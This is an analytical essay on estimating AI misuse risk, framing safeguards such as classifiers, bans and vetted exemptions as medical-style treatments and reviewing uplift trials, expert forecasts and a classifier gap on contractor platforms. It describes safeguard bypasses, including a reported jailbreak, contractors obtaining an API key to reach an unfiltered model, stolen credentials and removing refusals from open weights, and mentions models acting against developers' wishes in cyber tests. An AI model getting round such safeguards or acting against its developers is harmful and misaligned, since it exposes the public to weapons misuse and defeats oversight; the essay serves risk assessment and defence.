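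Other safeguards may protect the refusal training already in a model. When customers train a Claude model further on their own data, Anthropic normally filters that data for harmful material and runs automated tests to check that the model's harmlessness has not weakened. The company turns these protections off in a few cases it considers especially low-risk. Whether to turn them off is a treatment decision, even though the model already has refusal training.

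An external classifier is the easiest safeguard to count as a treatment, but the treatment also includes the fallback model that answers flagged requests. If the developer replaced the fallback with a stronger model, an attacker could get better answers even if the classifier stayed the same. For cyber requests to Fable 5.1, the fallback is usually Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests to Fable 5 that could serve good or bad ends, such as those about virology or toxicology.

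Account bans affect users, not the model's answers. Partly for that reason, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* proposes testing them separately. In the main test, members of the red team (people paid to try to defeat the safeguards) keep their accounts. The developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long a ban delays someone by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer can then combine the two results without interrupting the main test for each ban. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), after disrupting malicious operations, the company used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. A decision about bans may therefore also affect the classifiers.

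Vetted access can be a treatment or a rule about who is in the study. If Anthropic is deciding whether to admit more biologists to Mythos, the access rule is the treatment, and the estimate must cover everyone whose access would change. If the question is how much harm the current members might do, the rule defines the population. The two estimates could differ a lot, because the first includes applicants whom Anthropic would turn away and the second does not.

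Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a developer releasing a model doesn't control their practices. For a legislature that might make screening compulsory, screening is the treatment and the developer's classifiers are part of the background. Models might also weaken this safeguard. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that gets past screening and still works. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, well short of Anthropic's threshold for even low concern. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work in reality. Still, if a release estimate assumes that screening will remain as effective as it is today, it assumes something about the model as well as the DNA companies.

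Anyone can download open weights. As with stolen weights, users can run them without the developer's classifiers and try to train the refusals away. Releasing a model trained to refuse is like prescribing a drug, since the patient decides whether to take it. A drug trial with a treatment policy strategy includes patients who stop taking the drug, and an estimate for open weights should likewise include users who remove the refusals. The risk if every user left the refusals in place is a different estimand, and usually a less useful one for the release decision. The developer also gets only one chance to decide, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

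### Who is the patient?

Most medical treatments are judged by what happens to the people who receive them. Safeguards act on a model or its users, but the victims of an attack may never have used AI. In this respect, rabies control is a better comparison than statins. A town vaccinates dogs to protect people, and it can judge the program by human deaths.

The model is a poor choice for the unit of treatment. It receives the refusal training and the classifier, but the harm happens to other people, and the amount of harm depends on who uses the model.

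Users are more promising, because a developer knows something about each account and could try to predict its risk, as a doctor does for a patient. But one person can open several accounts, so a ban removes all future risk from that account, though it may barely change the risk from the person behind it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* bases its calculation on attempts, defined as a novice with less than $30,000 spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer estimates how the chance of success rises with time spent, and how long such people would be willing to keep going. Safeguards lower the risk by making the work take longer. This is a sensible way to build an estimate, but giving the risk per attempt as the final answer would be misleading, because safeguards can also discourage people from trying. Suppose that without safeguards 100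 people would try and 2 would succeed. With safeguards, only the 10 most determined try, and the expected number of successes is 0.5. The risk per attempt has risen from 2% to 5%, although the expected number of successful attacks has fallen by three quarters.

For a release decision, the outcome to count is harm to society over the horizon. The safety case also counts this harm, and suggests annual deaths or financial damage as possible measures. The developer treats the deployment, meaning the model together with its users. The drawback is that there is only one society, so there is no untreated group to compare it with.

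Harm to society also depends on what attackers would do instead. A banned user may switch to another company's model, which lowers the first model's misuse risk but may not lower total harm. Anthropic therefore distinguishes between the risk its models add to that already posed by other developers' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* gives an example, a reported bypass that led Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit a single software flaw. Every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including several older Claude models and some from competitors. The safeguard had failed to block something it was supposed to block, but an attacker could have got the same help from another model.

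### Describing the treatment

"With safeguards" is about as informative as "on medication", which leaves out the drug, the dose and how long the patient takes it. An official label may not be much more specific. Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 is an enhanced set for its more capable models. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to meet this standard with real-time classifiers, more powerful classifiers that look for bypasses afterwards, and exemptions for some users. By February 2026, it had changed the real-time classifiers repeatedly, given the after-the-fact classifiers less priority because it had not found their results actionable enough, and begun to exempt individual employees of large organisations instead of everyone there. Both arrangements were labelled ASL-3, so an estimate of risk "under ASL-3" could refer to either.

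A usable description states the components, version, coverage, exemptions and response rule. The table shows one for an imaginary public model.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Components | Refusal training, cyber and biology classifiers, a named fallback model, account bans |
| Version | The classifiers and fallback model in service on release day |
| Coverage | Every public interface and cloud platform; the cyber classifier blocks exploit writing but allows bug fixing |
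| Exemptions | 500 vetted security researchers, from the cyber classifier only |
| Response rule | Retrain the classifier within 14 days of confirming a serious bypass; suspend access if that fails |

The list of components should include ones that are easy to forget, such as the model's standing instructions. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, the instructions to Mythos 5.1 include safety guidance, and Anthropic found that this guidance improved how the model handled harmful requests. Another product built on the same model may have different instructions.

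A safeguard's version matters because evidence about one classifier may not apply to its replacement. After the reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the reported behaviour, so Fable 5 kept its name but had different safeguards. Before deploying significant changes to its biological and chemical classifiers, the company generally runs a new bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for bypasses.

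A description of a safeguard's coverage has to specify both the kinds of request it applies to and the places where it runs. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which is mostly useful to defenders, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be working. Anthropic sends identical test prompts through its own service and two cloud platforms to check that its classifiers block the same content on each. Such checks cover only the places someone thinks to include. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a large body of traffic went without the biological filters for eleven months.

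A description of a safeguard should include the number of exempt users as well as their category, because "vetted users only" could describe groups of very different sizes. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the biological and chemical classifiers, while most other exemptions covered a few hundred users in total. The main exception was Claude Gov, a version for people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance. Anthropic set no limit on the number of Claude Gov users beyond available capacity, and noted that millions of people hold such clearances.

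The response rule belongs in the description because two deployments with identical safeguards can respond differently when someone finds a bypass. A prescription can include a similar rule, such as raising the dose if blood pressure stays high. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes that the developer will correct a rising risk within one month, and says the month is an arbitrary placeholder for however long the developer expects to need. Anthropic leaves more to judgement. Its response depends on how widely known a bypass is, how well it works, and what each remedy would cost and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users. That may be sensible, but an estimate still needs an assumption about how quickly the company will act.

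A description of a safeguard system is complete enough when any two arrangements that fit it would lead to nearly the same risk. It usually has to include the fallback model but not the location of the servers. An estimate "without safeguards" needs the same detail about which components are missing and which remain.

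## Risk with no safeguards

No-safeguard risk is the counterpart of medicine's hypothetical risk, in which the patient never gets the treatment. Let s stand for the safeguards a developer plans to use, K for the named set that the estimate assumes to be absent, and s∖K for the same arrangement with K taken out. The no-safeguard risk for K is

R(s∖K) = E[Y(s∖K)],

with the unit, users, harm, time zero and horizon unchanged.

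In the medical version, nobody has started treatment at time zero, but a public model usually has safeguards from its first day. Removing K therefore means switching off measures that would otherwise be running and assuming that nobody switches them back on. Other measures then operate as they would without K, so removing the classifiers would also mean fewer bans.

### What "no safeguards" can mean

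"Without safeguards" may mean that a model has no safeguards at all, that it lacks one layer of them, or that every layer is running but someone has bypassed them all. The level of risk can differ greatly between these cases.

The risk with no safeguards should be estimated before any are built, because it indicates how much protection the model needs. This estimate also comes closest to the risk if the weights leaked. It still includes the effects of training-data filters and DNA screening unless it explicitly excludes them.

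The risk with one layer absent is useful for deciding whether to remove that layer, such as whether to lift a classifier for a group of biologists. It is a poor guide to the risk of removing more than one, because when a single layer is absent, the others still stop many of the attacks it would have stopped. Suppose that 100 attacks a year would succeed with no safeguards, and that each of two layers stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. With one layer 10 attacks succeed, and with both only 1 does. Removing either layer alone adds 9 attacks a year, so someone who had studied the layers separately might expect removing both to add 18, but it adds 99.

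When safeguard layers are present but defeated, the estimate also has to describe the bypass. Let Y(s, b) be the harm under safeguards s and bypass b, where b specifies who has the bypass, what it unlocks and how long it works. If every user had an effortless, complete, permanent and undetectable bypass, the result would be the same as having no layers. Real bypasses are more limited, because finding one takes time or skill, monitoring may still detect the person using it, and the developer can close it before a long project is finished. The risk given a bypass should therefore lie between the risk with the deployed safeguards working and the risk with every layer absent. This risk is the useful number for deciding how much to pay for reports of bypasses and how fast to repair them. Anthropic's February risk report assesses highly effective, publicly known bypasses separately from other threats.

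### Plans and expert ratings

No developer will release a dangerous model to the public without any safeguards just to measure the harm. Researchers instead test what the model can do, then what people can do with it, and then estimate how much harm would follow.

In a trial Anthropic ran in 2025, participants wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, both below the threshold for concern of 2.8 times. In February 2026, Sonnet 4 was still the most capable model Anthropic kept under its less extensive protections, ASL-2.

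A ratio of scores is an awkward basis for a threshold. With the control group at 25%, no model could have produced an uplift above 4 times, because scores cannot exceed 100%. If a more skilled control group had scored 40%, even perfect plans would not have reached an uplift of 2.8 times. A score of 63% also does not mean that a plan has a 63% chance of working, since one serious mistake can make an otherwise good plan fail.

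Both of those models are now several generations old. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means it offered rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. The experts rated the scenarios they produced as largely feasible, but those ratings reflect the experts' own knowledge as well as the model's help.

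Anthropic's science fellows also tried, with similar instructions, and their plans were only marginally feasible. They found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful answers. More generally, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch errors that other users carried forward. The same weights without safeguards gave different results depending on who used them, so the definition still has to include the population of users.

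Most participants used an early helpful-only version, and even that version refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the dangerous or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Any effect would have lowered the scores, as would the helpful-only version's weaker judgement, so the results are more likely to understate than overstate what the weights could do with no refusals. The system card is also inconsistent about which version produced the scores. In one place it says all the evaluations were run on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but in another it attributes several of the scores to the earlier helpful-only version.

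Mythos 5.1 did better on automated tests. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments, while human experts average 0.221. Anthropic calls such tests necessary but not sufficient, and gives more weight to the expert exercises. It concluded that the model may well be able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but cannot replace the rare specialists needed for new ones. Anthropic was less sure about the previous version, Mythos 5. In June 2026, it wrote that "unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", even though it placed that model below the same threshold for new weapons. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, a model outside the Mythos line, differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in this area, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable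 5.1.

The newest results are for Mythos 5.2. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from its system card, teams had 16 hours to work with the model on scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls below the threshold for new weapons, but doubts that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a model crossing it.

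### The Active Site laboratory trial

Someone with a good plan still has to do the laboratory work, which depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest and longest trial of its kind. Most of them work at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology.

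The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to deliver genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

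The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, the trial could not estimate the models' effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking the internet group's rate as given, the true success rate with models could have been anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. A trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

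The partial results somewhat favoured the group with language models. That group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached the intermediate step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the language models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check.

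Hong and colleagues state that the models' safety classifiers were off during the trial, which would leave any refusal training in place. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, more loosely describe "some relevant models having their biosecurity safeguards removed". The trial is therefore best read as evidence about models without one layer of safeguards. Any remaining refusal training probably mattered less here than it would in a test of weapons planning, because ordinary questions about growing cells are unlikely to trigger a refusal.

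Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. However, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to the models, and the group used general-purpose models from mid-2025. A practised user with a 2026 model might gain much more, but nobody has repeated the trial to test this.

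Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. Every kind of respondent expected too much of the models. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The specialists' error matters because most estimates of the harm from AI in biology depend on expert judgement.

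### Why uplift is not a probability of harm

Suppose a trial did find that a model made novices five times as likely to succeed. It would be natural to conclude that attacks had become five times as likely, but the trial would have measured only one factor among several. In simplified form, the expected number of disasters in a year is

N × a × p × e,

where N is the number of people in a position to try, a is the share of them who try that year, p is the chance that an attempt produces a working weapon, and e is the chance that the weapon then causes the stated harm. An uplift trial gives information about p, and only for people like its participants doing tasks like the ones in the trial. If almost nobody wants to try, a large uplift adds little risk. The risk can also rise by more than the uplift, because people who would once have thought the project hopeless may now attempt it.

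The uplift also applies to only part of the existing risk. If a share f of today's risk comes from people whom the model would help, and the model multiplies their chance of success by u, then the total risk is multiplied by

1 + f(u − 1),

with everything else unchanged. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the model group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did, a fivefold uplift. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which is a little over double. In the formula, that is what happens if f is about one third. The respondents did not calculate it this way, but a figure well below 1 is reasonable, since their definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether novices can make viruses.

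*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the same reasoning in more detail. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the Active Site trial, estimated the yearly chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. The baseline estimate is 0.15%. If AI models let an additional 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and help them plan an attack, the estimate rises to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

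In this scenario the number of people able to engineer a virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only about sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year, and that 0.06 per million people with a first degree in science would, even with AI help. Nobody has good data on such low rates, and they account for much of the uncertainty in the result. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work estimated a somewhat lower risk, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

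Righetti labels the estimates "pre-mitigation", which makes them some of the few published figures that come close to a stated no-safeguard risk. They leave out new measures that might follow once models have these abilities, but they include existing defences such as policing, through a separate allowance for people who are caught or stopped. That allowance is the same in both scenarios, although the second includes AI help with avoiding detection.

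The Active Site result does not show that models had reached Righetti's threshold, but it doesn't quite rule that out, because the upper end of its confidence interval is about ten percentage points above the internet group's success rate.

### The expert forecasts

The largest survey on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then revised their forecasts for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some stated ability, and for others that added protective measures. The table gives the experts' median answers to four of the questions.

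| Scenario | Median forecast for 2028 | Protective measures in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | Not specified |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | Not specified |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | Not specified |
| The same, with mitigations | 0.4% | Closed weights, measures against bypasses, and mandatory screening by companies that make DNA and similar molecules |

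The institute's summary doesn't specify which safeguards, if any, are in place in the scenario behind the 1.5% estimate, so each expert had to make an assumption. One might have imagined the protections companies had at the time of the survey, and another the stronger ones a company might add once its model passed such a test. The median of their answers therefore doesn't correspond to any single arrangement s. It is closest to a forecast of deployed-safeguard risk, not no-safeguard risk, given that models reach a certain ability and companies respond however each expert expects them to.

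The median in the fourth row is about two thirds lower than in the third scenario, because the listed measures were added. If the experts had already assumed all of those measures in the third scenario, the median should not have changed. Most of them must have expected the measures to be missing, partial or weak, but 1.25% is still not an estimate of the risk with every layer absent.

The 0.4% estimate with safeguards should be compared with the 1.25% estimate without them, because both concern the influenza scenario. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 1.5% and 0.4% figures but not the 1.25%, so a reader could easily subtract one from the other and credit safeguards with a reduction of 1.1 percentage points. The matching comparison gives a reduction of 0.85 points. AI developers can't take credit for all of that reduction, because the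 safeguards combine measures against bypasses with a requirement that frontier models have closed weights and a legal duty on other companies to screen their customers and orders. If screening accounted for most of the reduction, a developer that used the 0.4% to justify its classifiers would be crediting them with the effect of other companies' screening.

There are two reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. Taken literally, the second and third rows imply that an AI that does well on a test is more dangerous than one that has enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. The gap is small and may be noise, but reliable forecasts would surely reverse the order. The forecasts are also conditional, so they estimate the risk if an event happens, which can differ from how much the event itself changes the risk. An expert told that AI would match top virologists by early 2026 might raise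 their risk estimate partly because such a world would have faster AI progress in general, and not only because AI would help with virology.

Most of the experts expected that condition to be met after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey answers imply that the median expert's estimate should then have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But the panel that Parry and colleagues assembled later that year still gave a median forecast of 0.3% for 2028, which fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the Active Site results. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members and slightly different questions, but it suggests that people react less to an actual test score than they expected to when it was hypothetical.

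### Whether the unprotected world ever occurs

The objection that a hypothetical risk describes a world that never happens is stronger for AI than for medicine. Medical records usually include some untreated patients, but no frontier model has been publicly deployed with every safeguard off. For a closed model whose weights stay secure, the risk without safeguards does not forecast anything, and quoting it as "the risk from this model" would alarm people about events that the safeguards may well prevent. The estimate is still useful for deciding what protection to build, but nobody will be able to check it against real outcomes.

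Open weights come close to creating that world, because the developer's classifiers, monitoring, bans and vetting don't apply to downloaded copies. The risk without those safeguards is then nearly the same as the risk with the deployed safeguards, so the objection no longer holds. The mitigated scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute survey requires frontier models to have closed weights, so its 0.4% estimate doesn't cover a future in which anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

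Theft lies between these cases, because it may or may not happen. Recall model A, which would lead to 20 serious incidents a year without safeguards and leads to 1 with them. Suppose that the figure of 1 assumes that the weights stay secure, and that there is a 5% chance of a thief publishing them at the start of the year. The expected number of incidents is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95,

so an unlikely leak nearly doubles the risk. Anyone who refused to estimate the 20, on the grounds that the unprotected world is imaginary, would have no way to see this. The calculation also shows when the objection is harmless. If the chance of a leak were one in a thousand, the 20 would add only about 0.02 incidents a year.

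The figure of 20 applies only if the thief makes the model available to everyone. If the thief kept the weights private, the users would be one group with its own skills and aims. A state intelligence service, for example, might do more damage than a thousand curious novices, or might use the model only for espionage. This case needs a separate estimate because the users are different, even though the same safeguards are missing.

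## Risk under safeguards as deployed

Deployed-safeguard risk includes the effect of any gaps in the safeguards, so it can differ from the risk under the safeguards that the developer designed. Let s be the arrangement as designed, as before, and let s′ be the arrangement that users really meet. The deployed-safeguard risk is

R(s′) = E[Y(s′)].

Risk under safeguards as deployed has a medical counterpart in the ignore-treatment risk, which van Geloven and colleagues call the risk "under current care". An estimate of that risk holds only while doctors keep treating patients as they did in the records. Van Geloven and colleagues add that researchers often define current care poorly, which makes it hard to work out what current care would mean for a particular patient. A misuse forecast can have both problems. It assumes that the developer will keep running its safeguards, granting exemptions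 and repairing bypasses as it does now, and the developer may not know exactly what it is running.

Unlike risk without safeguards, risk under deployed safeguards describes a model as it is actually used, so real incidents are evidence about it. For common harms such as fraud, a developer could try to estimate the risk by counting incidents. The worst harms are too rare for that, so the developer has to calculate the risk from its parts.

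### Attempts, time and success

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* sets out such a calculation for one route to large-scale harm and one kind of attacker, a novice working alone. The calculation represents safeguards as extra time the attacker has to spend.

The calculation starts with the number of attempts a year, a, the average damage from a successful attempt, D, and the distribution f(t) of the time t that people invest in an attempt. The chance of success given t is p_none(t) for someone with no AI model and p_pre(t) for someone with a helpful-only version of the model ("pre" is short for pre-mitigation). Experts on the threat estimate all five inputs from their own judgement, and for p_pre(t) they also use tests of what the model can do.

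The last input is the delay that safeguards cause. Suppose a novice with the helpful-only version makes Q dangerous requests a month, so that r requests take r/Q months. With safeguards, the novice needs another E(r) months to get past them. To measure E(r), the developer pays a red team to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests from the safeguarded model. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the helpful-only version gives), and the developer plots each team member's progress against the time spent. Some people get past the safeguards faster than others, so the paper treats E(r) as a random quantity.

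The success curve for the safeguarded model, p_post(t), follows from the rule

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker who has obtained r answers has the same chance of success in both cases, but reaches that point later when there are safeguards. The three risks are then:

- with no model, R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
- with the unsafeguarded model, R(pre) = aD ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt
- with the safeguarded model, R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

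Each integral is the average chance of success over the lengths of time people invest. The uplift from releasing the safeguarded model is R(post) − R(none).

The paper prints the first formula with p_pre where p_none should be. This must be a slip, because the list of inputs defines p_none but none of the printed formulas uses it, and the text describes this step as the risk if the developer doesn't deploy the assistant. The slip would matter to anyone who copied the formula. Suppose, for example, that the safeguards triple the time all work takes, so nine months with the safeguarded model achieve as much as three months without safeguards. Suppose also that ten days of work with the unsafeguarded model are never enough.

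| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no model | Success with unsafeguarded model | Success with safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 6% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10% | 3% | 20% | 6% |

With 100 attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.45 with no model, 4.4 with the unsafeguarded model and 0.9 with the safeguarded one. The uplift from the safeguarded model is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 successes a year. The printed formula instead subtracts the unsafeguarded figure, giving 0.9 − 4.4 = −3.5, which would mean that releasing the model prevents 3.5 successes a year. Because safeguards only delay success in this calculation, the printed formula could never give a positive uplift, and every model would pass every safety threshold.

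The example also shows why a threshold should specify which quantity it limits. If all the attackers use the model, they cause 0.9 disasters a year with its help, which is the deployed-safeguard risk. The uplift is half that, because it excludes the disasters that would have happened anyway. The safety case states its main claim both as a limit on the risk the assistant poses and as a limit on how much it increases risk. If the threshold were 0.5 disasters a year, a developer would exceed the first limit but meet the second.

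Defences outside the AI model, such as better protection for power stations, would lower D or the chances of success but leave E(r) unchanged. The paper calls the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and says that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can make them err on the side of caution. The calculation covers only novices, so a developer would need separate estimates for criminal gangs and intelligence services.

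### Safeguards as designed and as delivered

The red team measures E(r) on a test version of the safeguards. The result applies to real users only if the safeguards they meet are at least as strong. In the safety case, the developer has to support the claim that they are, and also the claim that they will stay in place. The evidence for the second claim is the developer's own commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. A safeguard could also be missing for some users because the developer's own software leaves it off.

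Suppose that a share w of attempts reaches the model by a route without safeguards, and that the attackers on both routes are otherwise alike. Then

R(s′) = (1 − w) R(post) + w R(pre).

In the invented example, if w is 5%, the expected number of successes rises by a fifth, from 0.9 to about 1.08 a year. If w is 20%, it rises to 1.6. A red team cannot measure w by testing only the public version.

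The share w refers to attempts, and the share of traffic is a poor substitute for it. An unprotected route with 1% of the traffic might attract half the attempts if would-be attackers knew about it, or none if nobody knew.

### The contractor gap

In May 2025 Anthropic first released a model with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published that month, argued that the safeguards met the company's standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

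Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, a flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached any of the company's review systems. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

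After finding the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the users had written for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that might have been useful for either good or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

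The review could have missed some misuse. It found none in 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, but at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 34 of the 378 could still contain misuse. Misuse would also be easiest to mistake for legitimate work in those transcripts, and Anthropic says a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors before April 2026. The result also depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed.

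The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first risk report and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic listed protections including real-time classifiers and manual vetting of anyone exempt from the classifiers, but did not consider the human feedback platforms. In August, it raised the February rating to "low". The original rating described the risk under the safeguards as designed, R(s), but readers would naturally have taken it as the risk under the safeguards as deployed, R(s′).

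A risk rating can reasonably be raised even after a review finds no clear misuse, because the rating concerns what could have happened under the arrangement in force, rather than what did happen. A car with faulty brakes was dangerous to drive last month even if nobody crashed. The discovery also affects ratings of the present, because Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) agrees that these unknown problems are the main worry, and notes how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. Mowshowitz also suspects that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a way to avoid them, rather than a way to defeat them. In the formula above, that person's success would raise w and leave E(r) unchanged.

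The August report also raised its rating for a different risk, harm from models acting against their developers' wishes, from "very low" to "low". That change followed incidents in cybersecurity tests and was unrelated to the contractors. Mowshowitz doubts that the words have strict definitions, and without numbers, readers can't tell how much more risk "low" means than "very low".

The report describes a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. They used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem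 within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors got past the limits on access, so even an accurate description of the classifiers alone would not have covered this failure.

### Approved exemptions

An approved exemption also leaves some users without a classifier, but the developer chose to allow it. Exemptions are therefore part of both the design, s, and the deployed arrangement, s′, and an estimate of the risk under either should include them.

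The largest exemption with a stated limit was for 10,000 people at one life sciences company. The contractor gap left about five times as many people without classifiers, and Anthropic had not vetted the contractors itself.

Exempt users probably differ from the public in how often they would attempt an attack, how long they would persist and how likely they are to succeed. An estimate can allow for this by treating each group j separately:

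R(s′) = D × Σ aⱼ ∫ pⱼ(t) fⱼ(t) dt,

where Σ means adding up over the groups. A group of professional virologists might have a high chance of success but almost no attempts. A group of anonymous users might have the reverse.

Righetti's figures allow a rough estimate of how often attempts might occur. At the rate for biologists with doctorates (0.3 per million a year), 10,000 exempt scientists would make 0.003 attempts a year, or about one every 330 years. At the rate for science graduates (0.06 per million a year), 50,000 contractors would make the same number. This supports Anthropic's view that the gap probably did no harm.

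The calculation assumes that people join each group for reasons unrelated to misuse. One person who took a contractor's job to misuse an unprotected model would add more risk than the whole estimate. Vetting therefore has to find the few people who apply for an exemption because they want to misuse it, and an average rate for the profession is little help in assessing them.

### What detected misuse shows

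Developers report some of the misuse they find. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. In one case, criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another, a suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it.

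Such cases show that the risk of serious cybercrime with safeguards deployed is above zero, and they can also show how attackers get past a safeguard. In one of the ShinyHunters operations, attackers stole AI credentials from a victim's software suppliers and used one of the credentials for about three weeks. Vetting the credential's owner would not have prevented this, because the owner had done nothing wrong.

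The cases do not give a rate of misuse, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found and says they are not typical. They also cannot show directly how much harm the safeguards prevented or Claude added, because nobody observed what the same criminals would have done without Claude. Anthropic tries to judge Claude's contribution from the speed, scale and depth of each operation.

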